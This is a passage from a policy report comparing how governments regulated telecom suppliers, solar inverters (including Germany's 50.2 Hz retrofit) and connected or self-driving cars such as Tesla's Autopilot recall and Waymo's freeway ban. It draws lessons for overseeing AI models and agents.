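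Congress had dealt with those in a March 2020 law that set up a programme to pay for their removal. Carriers with up to ten million customers can apply, under the federal rules reproduced by CustomsMobile. The dates and sums below come mainly from the FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026), and the December 2025 count from Broadband Breakfast's *Nearly Half of Rip and Replace Projects Done, FCC Tells Congress* (2026).

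| Date | Progress |
|---|---|
| March 2020 | Congress creates the programme |
| 2022 | The FCC approves applications, but has $1.9 billion for estimated costs of $4.98 billion |
| December 2024 | Congress lets the FCC borrow the missing $3.08 billion |
| May 2025 | Carriers with up to two million customers get full funding and one year to finish |
| December 2025 | Carriers have completed 13 of 126 projects |
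| June 2026 | Carriers have completed 53 of 126 projects |

The 126 projects are applications from the smaller carriers. One company can file several, so there are fewer carriers than projects. The latest reporting round brought in 80 status updates. Recipients at first got only 39.5 per cent of their approved amounts. Completions rose fourfold in the six months to June 2026, after full funding arrived, which suggests that the shortage of money had caused much of the delay.

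There were other causes too. In the latest updates, about 35 per cent of recipients had trouble getting replacement equipment, twice the share six months earlier. Others were short of workers, had bad weather or were waiting for permits. The FCC gave most of the unfinished projects more time after their deadline of 8 May 2026. By the end of that month it had approved claims for $1.49 billion, about 30 per cent of the original cost estimate. It also proposed a $14,000 penalty for one company that refused to let inspectors in.

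The FCC has repaid its loan with money from a spectrum auction that raised $3.572 billion, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury after Spectrum Auction*. The removal still costs the public money, because the government could have spent the auction proceeds on something else.

Banning a supplier costs more after carriers have installed its equipment, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a rural carrier can buy a network from Huawei for $8 million or from a rival for $10 million, and either would last ten years. A ban before the purchase costs the carrier $2 million. A ban four years later makes it scrap equipment with six years of use left, worth about $4.8 million, and perhaps pay another $1 million to remove it. That comes to $5.8 million, nearly three times the cost of the earlier ban, not counting the higher price of the replacement.

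The $4.98 billion estimate is only a rough measure of the cost of delay. It includes the cost of new equipment, though carriers would eventually have had to replace some of the old equipment anyway. It excludes carriers too large to qualify, and it does not account for the risk during the six years that equipment Congress considered dangerous stayed in use. Although the FCC can count completed removals, there is no way to know how many attacks they prevented.

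### Europe's voluntary toolbox

In 2020 the European Union introduced the 5G Security Toolbox, a set of recommended measures that included using more than one supplier and restricting high-risk ones, but it left the choice to its members. Sweden barred Huawei and ZTE from new 5G networks that year. Only in 2024 did Germany agree with its operators to remove Huawei and ZTE parts from the core of their 5G networks by the end of 2026 and from some network management systems by the end of 2029. In 2023 the European Commission, the EU's executive, endorsed the concerns about the two companies and urged hesitant governments to act, according to CMS's *The CSA2 digital sovereignty or protectionism*.

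After years of frustration with this uneven record, the Commission proposed binding rules on 20 January 2026 in a revision of the EU's Cybersecurity Act. Euronews (2026) reported that the proposal covered suppliers to telecom networks, data centres, cloud services, connected devices and social media platforms. It also addressed risks that inspecting code could not settle. Cullen International's *Revised Cybersecurity Act CSA2 mechanism to restrict high risk ICT suppliers* (2026) explains that these "non-technical" risks include the chance that a foreign government will influence a supplier to disrupt its service or hide weaknesses in its products.

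Under the original plan, the Commission could have designated a country as a source of cybersecurity risk. It could then have treated suppliers with ties to that country as high-risk and excluded them from essential infrastructure. Mobile operators would have had 36 months to remove those suppliers' equipment.

Jones Day's *EU Cybersecurity Act 2 Advances Amid Member States Concerns Over EU Competence* (2026) reports that in May 2026 governments asked for clearer methods of identifying high-risk suppliers, and some questioned whether the EU had the legal power to act. Telecompaper's *EU states call for flexible deadline to remove risky suppliers* reports that they also wanted a more flexible deadline that reflected the level of risk and the available alternatives. Science and Technology Daily's *Cybersecurity Rules Shouldn't Undermine Europe's 5G, 6G Buildout* (2026) publicised a warning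 from the chief executives of 17 European operators that removal could use up money needed for 5G and 6G networks. Both the newspaper and the operators have an interest, because the Chinese state owns the newspaper and the operators would have to do the work, but the American programme shows that the cost is real.

According to Kitson (2026), in *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China*, member states had dropped the power to designate countries by early December 2026 because they feared economic retaliation from China, but had kept the power to ban or remove equipment from individual companies. Huawei therefore still faces restrictions. The plan is not yet law. Governments must still agree a text with the European Parliament, where at least one member has criticised the retreat. In February, DLA Piper's *EU Commission looks to strengthen EU cybersecurity resilience and capabilities*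 (2026) described adoption as more likely in 2027 than in 2026.

Dropping country designations may make the law slower to use. Regulators would have to build a case against each company, and a new supplier could enter the market before they finished. However, a company could answer a case about its conduct and ownership, whereas it can do nothing about its nationality.

### What carries over to AI

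The biggest difference between telecom and AI is the number and kind of users. Britain had to deal with a handful of large operators that already answered to a regulator. Anyone can run an open-weight model without asking permission, and a company may not know which model is inside the software it has bought. Duties like those on phone operators could still work for hospitals, banks and power companies, which already have regulators, but would do little about small firms or fraudsters.

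Inspectors of AI would have one advantage over those in Banbury, because a hospital that downloads an open-weight model can compute a short digital fingerprint of the file and check that it matches the version a laboratory tested. With a closed model, the hospital has to trust the provider, which may change the model at any time. But inspectors can't read a model's billions of parameters as they would source code, so they have to rely mainly on testing its behaviour. In Banbury, 39 specialists with readable code could provide only limited assurance about one company's products, so a regulator should not expect much more from a short test of a model.

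Equipment authorisation suits machines that have a model number and pass through a port. It could cover a robot or medical device that contains AI, but a downloaded model does not go through customs. Removing a banned supplier's product may be cheaper for AI than for telecom, because a company can switch models without replacing equipment on towers. The software and machines around a model are harder to replace, so it would help a public buyer to test whether it can change suppliers before it depends on one.

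Governments introduced most of these measures for national security, and any success there doesn't prove that similar measures would make AI safe. Replacing Huawei with a European supplier reduces China's possible influence over a network, even if the new equipment has as many faults. It doesn't address ordinary bad engineering, which is what the inspectors in Banbury found. Similarly, a ban on Chinese models might protect a hospital from foreign interference, but a scheduling agent built on an American model could still tell a patient with chest pain to wait days for an appointment.

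## Solar: grid connection rules and control of inverters

Telecom regulators dealt with a handful of large operators, but solar power systems belong to millions of households, farms and companies, too many for any agency to supervise one at a time. Grid operators have still controlled how these systems behave by setting conditions for connecting them. In Germany, one of those conditions turned out to be dangerous, and correcting it took years of work on several hundred thousand systems.

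### How production moved to China

Bell Laboratories in the United States demonstrated the first practical silicon solar cell in 1954, and American, Japanese and European companies led the industry until China overtook them. *China currently dominates global solar PV supply chains*, from the International Energy Agency (IEA), reports that China invested more than $50 billion in new factories after 2011, ten times as much as Europe, and that its share of every manufacturing stage rose above 80 per cent.

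Manufacturers make solar panels from polysilicon, a very pure form of silicon. They cast it into blocks, slice the blocks into wafers, turn each wafer into a cell and assemble the cells into a module, or panel. The IEA's *Recent trends* puts China's share of supply in 2024 at 80 per cent for modules and 90 per cent for wafers and polysilicon. The IEA expects these shares to fall by 2030, but only to just over 70 and 80 per cent respectively, as India expands production and the United States makes nearly all its own modules.

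Wafer production is the hardest stage to replace. In 2024 the world made enough wafers for 804 gigawatts (GW) of panels, 97 per cent of them in China, according to pv magazine's *Thirty-five countries now operate GW-scale annual PV markets* (2025). Factories elsewhere made enough for about 24 GW. pv magazine Australia (2026) reports IEA modelling in which factories outside China could, in theory, have met most non-Chinese demand for the final stages of production, but module factories can't run without wafers.

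Scale has not made the manufacturers rich. Module prices have fallen by about half since 2023, and the ten largest firms lost $4.5 billion in 2024. The law professor Angela Huyue Zhang argues in Arab News' *Overcapacity is China's biggest AI advantage* that building too many factories will also help China deploy AI, because it makes cars, drones and robots cheap. Solar supports her point about low prices, but it also shows that a country can dominate an industry while much of the benefit goes to foreign customers.

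### Why the inverter matters more than the panel

A solar panel has no software and produces direct current whenever light falls on it. The grid uses alternating current, which reverses direction many times a second, so every connected system needs an inverter to convert the panels' output. The inverter also measures the grid's voltage and frequency and uses these readings to control whether the system feeds in power. Many inverters have an internet or mobile connection through which the manufacturer can monitor them and change their software.

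Rules about panels therefore affect who earns money from them, but regulators can change what happens on the grid through rules about inverters. Inverters are also easier than panels to buy from non-Chinese suppliers. Chinese companies supply more than 80 per cent of Europe's inverters, but S&P Global's *EU PV, storage inverter funding ban could reflect shift toward clean energy* (2026) estimates that European factories could make about 100 GW a year, while Europe needs about 60 GW. European models might cost 10 to 20 per cent more, which would add little to the price of a whole project.

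### Germany's 50.2 hertz problem

Alternating current in continental Europe runs at 50 hertz (Hz), or cycles per second. The frequency rises when power stations supply more electricity than customers use, and falls when they supply less. Until 2011, German rules required generators on the low-voltage network, which serves homes and small businesses, to disconnect if the frequency reached 50.2 Hz. This was harmless when there were few such generators, because disconnecting a few rooftop solar systems would slightly reduce the excess supply.

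Then subsidies made solar panels popular, and manufacturers built the same threshold into every inverter. *Grid-related ancillary services*, from Germany's economics ministry (BMWi), reports that if the frequency reached 50.2 Hz on a sunny day, about 9 GW of solar would switch off at once. That is the output of 9 to 13 large power stations, and the reserves of the whole European grid could replace only 3 GW of it. A slight excess of electricity could therefore cause a severe shortage, and possibly a blackout.

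Every inverter worked exactly as the rule required, so testing them one at a time would not have revealed the problem. DNV's *The German 50.2 Hz problem* argues for testing the system as well as its components. DNV sells testing services and so has an interest in that conclusion, but this example supports it.

Network operators and the solar industry planned the repair together in FNN's *Study on the 50.2Hz Problem* (2011). They excluded systems installed before September 2005 and those of 10 kilowatts (kW) or less, which spared most family homes. About a third of the remaining systems would get settings close to the new standard. The rest would still cut off automatically, but at frequencies that varied by inverter type, so they would no longer all switch off together. Electricians would have to visit most sites, because remote maintenance was often possible only for systems much larger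 than 100 kW.

An ordinance of July 2012 put this into law, requiring local network operators to do the work and owners to cooperate. A guide from the municipal utility Stadtwerke Flensburg, *technische Vorgaben für die SystemStabilitätsVerordnung (SysStabV)* (2012), gives the operators three years to finish. Owners had little reason to resist, since the network operators paid, and the companies that run the long-distance grid refunded half the cost.

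| Date | Systems | Capacity | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2011, planned | 315,000 | About 9 GW | €65–175 million, or roughly €200–550 per system |
| September 2013, completed so far | 14,330, with 193,717 inverters | Not stated | About €12.7 million |
| End of 2018, whole programme | About 500,000 | About 14.5 GW | Not stated |

The 2013 figures come from Netztransparenz's *System Stability Regulation*, a page run by the long-distance grid companies. They work out to about €66 per inverter, but some bills may not yet have arrived. The 2018 figures cover the whole solar programme, including systems on higher-voltage networks, which may explain part of the increase since the plan.

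Even identifying the inverters was difficult. The grid companies published a list that matched each model to its new settings, but some SMA and Schüco units displayed an internal channel name instead of their model, so electricians had to look for the type plate. pv magazine (2014) reported that the upgrade of about 90,000 medium-sized systems had missed its May deadline because it involved so many network operators, owners, installers and manufacturers.

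Döring, Beier and colleagues (2018) report in *Einordnung des Verhaltens dezentraler Erzeugungsanlagen bei Frequenzabweichungen*, a study for the ministry, that the work was complete by the end of 2018. Some danger remained, as they estimated that low-voltage systems with the old behaviour could still supply between 2.65 and 3.35 GW at once, close to the limit of 3.16 GW that Europe's grid operators had set for Germany. Only Italy had carried out a similar programme. France, Belgium and the Czech Republic preferred to wait for their old inverters to wear out, although all these countries share one grid and a mass shutdown in one would affect the others.

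Engineers also found the opposite fault in wind farms and other plants with a total capacity of 27 GW. These plants would disconnect if the frequency fell to 49.5 Hz, when the grid would already be short of power. Germany started a second programme in 2015 to refit about 19,600 of them.

### Putting the behaviour into the standard

Germany changed the rule for new systems in 2011, before it repaired the old ones. New inverters reduce their output gradually as the frequency rises above 50.2 Hz. In their simulations, Döring and colleagues assumed a "droop" of 5 per cent, so output would fall from full power to zero if the frequency rose by 5 per cent, or 2.5 Hz. At 50.7 Hz, an inverter would therefore have cut its output by a fifth (0.5 ÷ 2.5), and 9 GW of solar would lose 1.8 GW, instead of all 9 GW at 50.2 Hz.

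The United States made a similar change. The 2003 edition of IEEE 1547, the American technical standard for connecting small generators, required them to disconnect when voltage or frequency left a narrow range. The 2018 edition requires them to stay connected through short disturbances and to be able to help steady the voltage. Such a standard is not binding until a regulator or utility adopts it. California moved early through Rule 21, which sets the connection terms for the state's large private utilities. From September 2017, the rule required new inverters to perform a first set of these functions automatically.

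Installers complied because customers couldn't switch on their panels without the utility's permission to operate, and a customer whose panels earn nothing may not pay the installer. Manufacturers could certify a model once and sell it throughout the state, where a model without the required functions had no market. The utility had reason to enforce the rule because it would have to deal with any blackout. Because of these incentives, compliance depended very little on finding and punishing offenders.

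Grid connection gives unusually strong leverage by the measure used for the spammers' banks. Almost all the risky activity passes through it, and an owner who wants to sell electricity cannot switch to another grid. Owners who disconnect entirely can no longer endanger the grid. But grid operators still have to check that the equipment works as promised. Clean Energy Wire's *Solar power poses no risk to German grid stability* reports that a later German law requires them to test regularly whether they can control solar systems.

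### Who else can control the inverter

Remote access makes a mistake shared by many inverters cheaper to fix, but it also makes a deliberate attack easier. If Germany's old inverters had been online, their manufacturers might have corrected them in days. A manufacturer, or anyone who broke into its servers, could also have used the connection to switch them all off.

In May 2025 Reuters reported that American experts had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese inverters, and cellular radios in some batteries. EMSNow's *Rogue communication devices found in Chinese solar power inverters* reproduces the report, which relied on two unnamed people and did not establish how many machines the experts had examined. Bruce Schneier, a security specialist, called it "short on fact and long on innuendo" in *Communications Backdoor in Chinese Power Inverters* (2025).

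The US Department of Energy later inspected about 30 inverters. Two had communications that differed from their documentation, but the department judged both cases unintentional and not malicious, according to pv magazine's *U.S. authorities find no definitive evidence of hidden devices* (2026). Manufacturers often document only the features they have activated, which can make an ordinary spare radio look suspicious. But the sample was small, and if one inverter in a hundred contained a hidden device, a random sample of 30 would miss them all about 74 per cent of the time.

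The openly documented access may matter more than hidden radios. Reuters also reported that in November 2024 someone in China remotely disabled inverters in the United States and elsewhere, and that a commercial dispute followed between two suppliers, Deye and Sol-Ark. Disabling the inverters required neither a hidden radio nor a motive of national strategy.

Lithuania passed a law the same month that blocks remote access from China to solar, wind and battery installations above 100 kW. The law addresses remote control, which is the actual danger, but its threshold repeats part of the old German error by leaving out small systems. A hundred thousand rooftop systems of 10 kW add up to 1 GW, and one manufacturer may be able to control them all remotely.

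In April 2026 the European Commission stopped EU funds from supporting new projects with inverters from high-risk suppliers, using its control over funding instead of a new law. CMS's *EU moves to restrict EU-backed financing for projects using high-risk inverters* explains that these suppliers include those with owners in high-risk countries. Projects already under way could be exempt only if the Commission knew of them by 1 May and they were ready for a decision by 1 November. Euronews' *EU rejects calls to delay phase-out of Chinese power inverters* (2026) reported that the Commission refused the solar industry's request for more time.

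S&P Global's analysts expect the funding rule to affect about a fifth of projects, mostly large ones. Homeowners can still install Chinese inverters if they don't use EU money. In October an expert group urged the Commission to close this gap by restricting high-risk suppliers in every part of the market, down to plug-in panels (*EU expert group urges curbs on high-risk solar suppliers*, 2026). A draft from September would target individual companies rather than countries, a retreat that governments also made over telecom suppliers. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie forecasts that the restrictions will reduce EU solar and storage installations by 3 per cent between 2027 and 2030 (*EU restrictions on inverters could cut European solar deployment*, 2026).

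The United States went further in July 2026, when the FCC (2026) put all foreign-made inverters on its Covered List, regardless of the manufacturer's nationality. As with telecom equipment, this stops new models from getting approval and leaves installed ones in place. Three weeks later, a second FCC notice (2026) limited the ban to inverters that can both feed the public grid and communicate externally. The ban no longer covers an inverter that powers an isolated cabin, for example, because it poses only a local risk. The FCC also lets manufacturers send protective updates to older units, because without them the ban would have made existing equipment less safe.

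Security is only part of the motive. The law firm Stoel Rives points out in *It Happened* that a foreign manufacturer's exemption depends on a commitment to produce in the United States, not on how secure its product is. An American-made inverter with poor software could still be open to attack.

### Tracing where a panel came from

US law has also tried to control solar goods by their origin. The Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, which took effect in June 2022, bars imports of anything made wholly or partly in Xinjiang unless the importer can prove that no forced labour was involved. This region of western China produces much of the world's polysilicon, and importers of panels had to document every step of production back to the raw quartz.

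The law stopped a lot of equipment at first. The customs agency told Reuters that it had seized 1,053 shipments of solar equipment between June and late October 2022 and had released none. Imports later recovered as manufacturers supplied the American market with panels made from other polysilicon, including some from Germany and the United States. Researchers at Sheffield Hallam University reported in 2023 that some companies had set up separate supply chains for the United States while still using Xinjiang polysilicon for customers elsewhere.

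American buyers could therefore be more confident about their own panels, but the effect on workers in Xinjiang was probably much smaller, since the polysilicon could still be sold in other countries. An inverter rule avoids this problem because the harm it addresses happens on the grid it protects. A manufacturer that ships its old model to another continent does not make the German grid any less safe.

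A rule about the origin of AI models would be even harder to enforce, because anyone can modify a downloaded model and give it a new name.

### What would play the grid's part for AI?

Solar owners accepted the grid's conditions because they needed to connect to it. A downloaded open-weight model needs no such connection, while a closed model needs one that its supplier controls. Shutting down Fable 5 was therefore more like remotely disabling inverters than applying a grid operator's connection rule.

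Internet providers would be a poor substitute for a grid operator, even though they carry most of the traffic between AI services and their users. Encryption hides what that traffic contains, and a model on a hospital's own server may send none at all. Internet providers also have no measure of harm comparable to a grid operator's measurements of how each power plant affects the grid's frequency.

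AI as a whole currently has no equivalent of the grid. The closest equivalents are the systems an AI agent must enter before it can act. A hospital's record system could refuse any booking agent that did not identify its version, limit its cancellations per minute and hand urgent cases to a person. The hospital would not need to know which model the agent used. Banks could do something similar for agents that make payments. Each system would cover only one kind of activity, and none would stop a fraudster from using a model to write letters.

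Anyone who writes such conditions could also repeat the 50.2 Hz mistake. Suppose a rule tells every booking agent to pass its patients to a clerk whenever the record system takes more than five seconds to respond. The rule is sensible for one hospital, but if a thousand hospitals share a record service and each hospital's agent is talking to 50 patients, one slowdown will send 50,000 people to the telephone queues at once. This could happen even if every agent had passed its own test. Agents would avoid the rush if they handed over patients gradually, starting with the most urgent. A trial with many agents on the same system could expose the fault before the rule became compulsory.

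A regulator would also need to know which agents had the old behaviour and who would pay to change them. Someone would have to install the change on site for agents inside closed networks, as was the case for most of Germany's inverters.

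## Cars and other connected machines: the leverage of hardware makers

Germany had to send electricians to its solar inverters, but many carmakers can change how their cars behave after sale by sending out new software. That software is increasingly AI. A driver-assistance system uses neural networks to find the road, other cars and pedestrians in camera images, and then it steers and brakes. The model comes with the car and the owner doesn't choose it, so cars offer evidence about what happens when a government regulates AI through the company that makes the machine.

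These systems differ in how much they leave to a person. Tesla's Autopilot is a Level 2 system on the car industry's scale, so the driver must watch the road the whole time. Waymo's taxis are Level 4 and have nobody at the wheel.

### Approval before sale

The EU, Japan and many other countries require type approval before a manufacturer can sell a new model. Two UN regulations extended this to software. R155 covers cyber security and R156 covers updates, and the EU has applied both to new types of car since July 2022 and to all new cars since July 2024. The process has five steps:

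1. An approval authority audits the company. The manufacturer must show how it finds and handles security risks, including those in its suppliers' parts, and how it tests, records and delivers updates. Each certificate lasts up to three years.
2. The authority, or a laboratory working for it, examines a sample of the new model. If the company followed its procedures and the car passes, the authority approves the type.
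3. The manufacturer builds every car to the approved design and certifies each one itself.
4. Before an update, the manufacturer checks whether the new software would affect anything the authority approved, such as braking. If so, the company must get the approval extended first. If not, it can send the update and keep a record.
5. The manufacturer monitors attacks on cars already in use and reports to the authority at least once a year.

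R156 also requires a car to return to its old software or a safe state if an update fails. Approved software carries an identification number, so an inspector can check which version a car has. This is much easier than matching binary code to source code, which took Huawei's inspectors years. But it relies on the manufacturer to change the number when the software changes.

The fourth step is the weakest, because the company itself first judges whether its update matters. R155 and R156 also assess how a company manages software, but a well-managed company can still release a system that drives badly. A separate regulation, R171, has set requirements for driver assistance since September 2024, including checks on whether the driver is paying attention.

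### Recalls and operating permits

In the United States, car manufacturers certify that their own cars meet federal safety standards and can sell them without prior government approval. If complaints or crash reports later suggest a defect, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opens a preliminary evaluation, does a deeper engineering analysis if necessary, and can then press for a recall. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report it within five working days and repair it for free. If NHTSA doubts that the repair worked, it can open another investigation, called a recall query.

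Recalls used to depend on owners taking their cars to a garage, and many never did. An over-the-air update can reach almost every car within weeks.

Driverless taxis also need permission to operate, and in California they need it from two agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approves where and in what conditions a company may drive, and the Public Utilities Commission then reviews its passenger safety plan. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* shows that the DMV approved a larger operating area on 21 November 2025. The commission approved the matching safety plan nearly nine months later, according to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026). The state can narrow an existing permit much faster, within days.

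### Tesla's update to two million cars

In December 2023 Tesla recalled 2 million cars to correct a fault in Autopilot. NHTSA had investigated roughly 1,000 crashes over two years and found that Autopilot gave drivers a false sense of security (ABC 17 News, *Safety regulator probing whether Tesla's recall of 2 million vehicles with Autopilot*). Tesla itself described the defect as controls that "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse" (quoted in NHTSA, *RQ24009 Open Resume*). It disagreed with the agency's findings but agreed to add warnings and alerts (Electrek, 2024).

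In April 2024 NHTSA opened a query into whether Tesla's recall had fixed Autopilot. *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (PropertyCasualty360, 2024) reports that at least 20 crashes had involved cars that already had the update. NHTSA had also tested cars with the driver-monitoring camera covered, and found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began. Part of the remedy took effect only if the owner opted in, and a driver could easily reverse it. Phil Koopman, who studies automated driving at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2024) that Tesla had tried "to do the least possible remedy".

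Twenty crashes among 2 million cars don't prove that the update failed, because nobody can tell from that number whether crashes per mile fell. The camera test is better evidence, since it checked the repair directly. The opt-in matters too. If 60 per cent of owners switched on an optional safeguard and a quarter of those later switched it off, it would protect only 45 per cent of cars, even though the company could truthfully report that it had updated them all. (These percentages are invented.)

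### China after the Xiaomi crash

On 29 March 2025 a Xiaomi SU7, an electric car, crashed on an expressway in Anhui province, killing three university students. By Xiaomi's account, the car was using driver assistance at 116 kilometres an hour when it detected an obstacle at roadworks, warned the driver and began to slow down. The driver took over about a second later, and within a few more seconds the car hit a concrete barrier at about 97 kilometres an hour. At 116 kilometres an hour, a car covers 32 metres a second, so a driver who had stopped paying attention would have had very little room to recover.

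China had already begun tightening its rules. A notice in February 2025 required carmakers to register updates with the government, to get approval for those that changed certified features, and to treat an update that repaired a safety defect as a recall. After the crash, the industry ministry called in dozens of companies and told them to stop advertising driver assistance as "autonomous" or "smart" driving, to stop testing unfinished functions on customers, and to send fewer updates.

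In September 2025 Xiaomi recalled 116,887 SU7s through a software update, because their motorway assistance might not recognise or respond properly to extreme situations. The ministry also proposed a mandatory safety standard for Level 2 systems, planned to start in 2027. China's separate standards for cyber security and software updates, which resemble the UN rules, have applied to new types of car since January 2026.

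China now checks more updates before drivers receive them, while NHTSA mostly investigates afterwards. The Chinese approach could have caught a weak remedy like Tesla's, but it may also delay a good one. It is hard to tell which works better because China, unlike the United States, doesn't publish crash reports on driver assistance. The advertising rules are less burdensome than reviewing updates, and they address one likely cause of these crashes, people's excessive trust in Level 2 systems.

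### Waymo and the closed lanes

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, also had trouble with roadworks. According to the company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), six of its driverless cars in Phoenix passed signs for closed ramps and entered construction zones in April 2026. On 18 May, seven more did something similar near San Francisco, driving between the cones. The software had failed to recognise the zones or had given too much weight to avoiding other hazards.

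Waymo restricted freeway driving and wrote new software, which it installed on all 3,871 affected cars between 16 and 29 June. It owns the cars, so it had no customers to notify or persuade. Its cars began returning to freeways on 25 June.

The problem came back in the autumn. Waymo's cars were involved in eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) describes the two that drew most attention. On 5 November, three cars entered a closed section of Route 101. The next day, another tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer had to swerve in front of it.

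On 11 November California's DMV banned Waymo from the state's freeways, restricting its permits for both passenger service and driverless testing (*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026). To return, Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond safely to construction zones and emergency vehicles, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). Waymo replied that the incidents that preceded the ban had caused no collisions or injuries. It also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the DMV has no authority, but kept its taxis running on ordinary streets.

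The permit let California act within a week of the Route 101 incident. NHTSA's first Autopilot investigation took more than two years, though it concerned far more cars and many different owners. The permit also puts the burden of proof on the company, which loses freeway business every day until it satisfies the DMV.

On 19 November Waymo filed two further recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One concerned closed lanes and had no remedy yet, so Waymo was keeping the cars off freeways in the meantime. The other followed a collision at a junction, where a car obeyed a police officer's directions and something then temporarily blocked the officer from view. Waymo had finished the update for this second problem on 6 November, before it filed the recall, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

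Waymo issued an earlier recall because its cars would stop for school buses with flashing red lights but sometimes set off again too soon, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo had updated every car by the time it filed the report. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is nevertheless investigating incidents in Austin from January 2026, and in November NHTSA opened a recall query.

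| Update | Vehicles | Aim | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, December 2023 | 2 million | Keep drivers attentive | At least 20 crashes by spring 2024, and no change in warnings when NHTSA covered the camera |
| Waymo, late 2025 | 3,067 | Stay stopped for school buses | Most of the reported violations came after the update |
| Waymo, June 2026 | 3,871 | Stay out of freeway construction zones | Eleven more incidents in closed lanes in October and November |

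In all three cases the manufacturer could deliver the update easily, but it was harder to confirm that the update had fixed the problem. A mechanic who replaces a faulty airbag can check that the new part is there, while a change to a driving model may work in every situation that engineers have tried and fail in the next one. We can't tell from the counts in the table how much each update helped, because more driving also produces more incidents. Regulators were still right to ask whether the repairs had worked.

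Showing that a rare fault has been fixed takes a lot of driving. If a company's cars cover *n* miles without the fault, it can be 95 per cent confident that the fault's rate is below about 3/*n* per mile. To show that cars enter closed lanes less than once in a million miles, the company would therefore need about 3 million miles without an incident, in places with enough roadworks to make the test fair. Each important change to the software would weaken the earlier evidence. Simulations and test tracks can reduce the mileage needed if they reproduce the conditions that caused the fault.

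### A good average and a bad habit

Waymo's taxis seem much safer than human drivers overall. Waymo reports 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026, with 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 per cent below the human benchmark of 3.77. It also reports 95 per cent fewer crashes that cause serious injury or death.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that insurers fund, also found that Waymo's cars crashed 68 per cent less often than human drivers. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

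Waymo's own figures show a 90 per cent reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco, the largest in any of its cities. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports that the institute found a reduction of only 35 per cent there, compared with 76 per cent in Phoenix. The two analyses cover different mileage and probably count different crashes, but a gap this wide suggests that the estimated benefit depends heavily on the method.

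Neither result settles the argument over the ban. Waymo's human benchmark excludes freeways, so it can't show whether the company drives more safely there than people do. If it does, the ban could cause more injuries by putting passengers back in cars with human drivers. But even if the average injury rate is low, the same error in thousands of identical cars can repeatedly endanger road workers, who didn't choose to share a closed lane with a taxi. The DMV's order addressed this risk by banning one kind of driving and allowing the rest.

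### The American rule on Chinese connections

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule on connected vehicles with a different aim, to stop China or Russia from using cars to collect data on Americans or taking control of the cars remotely. The rule applies to passenger vehicles of up to about 4.5 tonnes and covers two kinds of technology. One is the connectivity system, the hardware and software that link a car to the outside world by mobile network, satellite, Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. The other is software for automated driving at Level 3 and above.

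| What the rule prohibits | From |
|---|---|
| Connectivity or automated-driving software from companies with sufficient ties to China or Russia | Model year 2027 |
| Sales of connected cars by manufacturers under Chinese or Russian ownership or control, even if they build the cars in America | Model year 2027 |
| Connectivity hardware from companies with such ties | Model year 2030, or January 2029 for parts without a model year |

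Manufacturers and importers must send the department a declaration of conformity every year, normally at least 60 days before the first sale or import. They certify that they have investigated their suppliers and are not doing anything the rule prohibits, and they must keep the evidence for ten years. The department dropped a proposal to make companies document every component, so the rule depends heavily on how well carmakers know their suppliers' suppliers. The department can grant individual exceptions, usually with conditions.

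The rule exempts most open-source software. It also lets carmakers keep Chinese code written before 17 March 2026, as long as no company under Chinese or Russian control maintains or alters it afterwards. The rule is therefore concerned more with who can change the code than with where it came from. Lithuania took a similar approach to inverters, blocking remote access from China but leaving the machines in place.

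Tests in Norway show why remote access worries governments. In 2025 Ruter, which runs public transport in Oslo, examined a new bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong. It found that Yutong could remotely access the bus's software, including the battery control system, for updates and diagnostics. In theory Yutong could have stopped the bus. Ruter found no sign that it had tried, and many Western manufacturers have the same kind of access to their own vehicles. The American rule would not have covered this bus because the bus is too heavy.

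It is too early to know how much safer the rule has made people. A 100 per cent tariff already kept almost all Chinese-built electric cars out of the United States, so the rule has so far mainly affected non-Chinese companies that use Chinese parts, code or capital. The Italian tyre maker Pirelli, for example, warned in 2025 that having the Chinese state company Sinochem as its largest shareholder could obstruct American sales of its sensor-equipped tyres. Waymo's new Ojai taxi is a more awkward case because the Chinese carmaker Zeekr builds the vehicle and Waymo installs its own driving system in the United States.

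The rule does nothing for ordinary road safety. It would not have blocked the software that drove cars past school buses and into roadworks, because American companies wrote it. It would still ban a Chinese car with a perfect crash record. The automated-driving part of the rule also excludes Level 2 driver assistance, which is what most drivers actually use. A regulator who wants both security and safety therefore needs two sets of rules, because a car can meet one without meeting the other.

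### Robots and drones

Cars come closest to a machine that a government can approve, track and repair. Governments could come to oversee robots in the same way, but much of the supply chain for robots is already in China. Rhodium Group cites a Morgan Stanley estimate from February 2025 that Chinese companies make up 63 per cent of the supply chain for humanoid robots. They dominate actuators, sensors, batteries and motors. Replacing the Chinese parts in Tesla's second-generation Optimus would raise its cost from $46,000 to $131,000.

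This gives China power over how many robots other countries can build, but not necessarily over what the robots do. A firm that supplies a motor may have no way to update the robot that contains it. The company that signs the robot's software updates has much more influence over its behaviour, and for Optimus that company is American.

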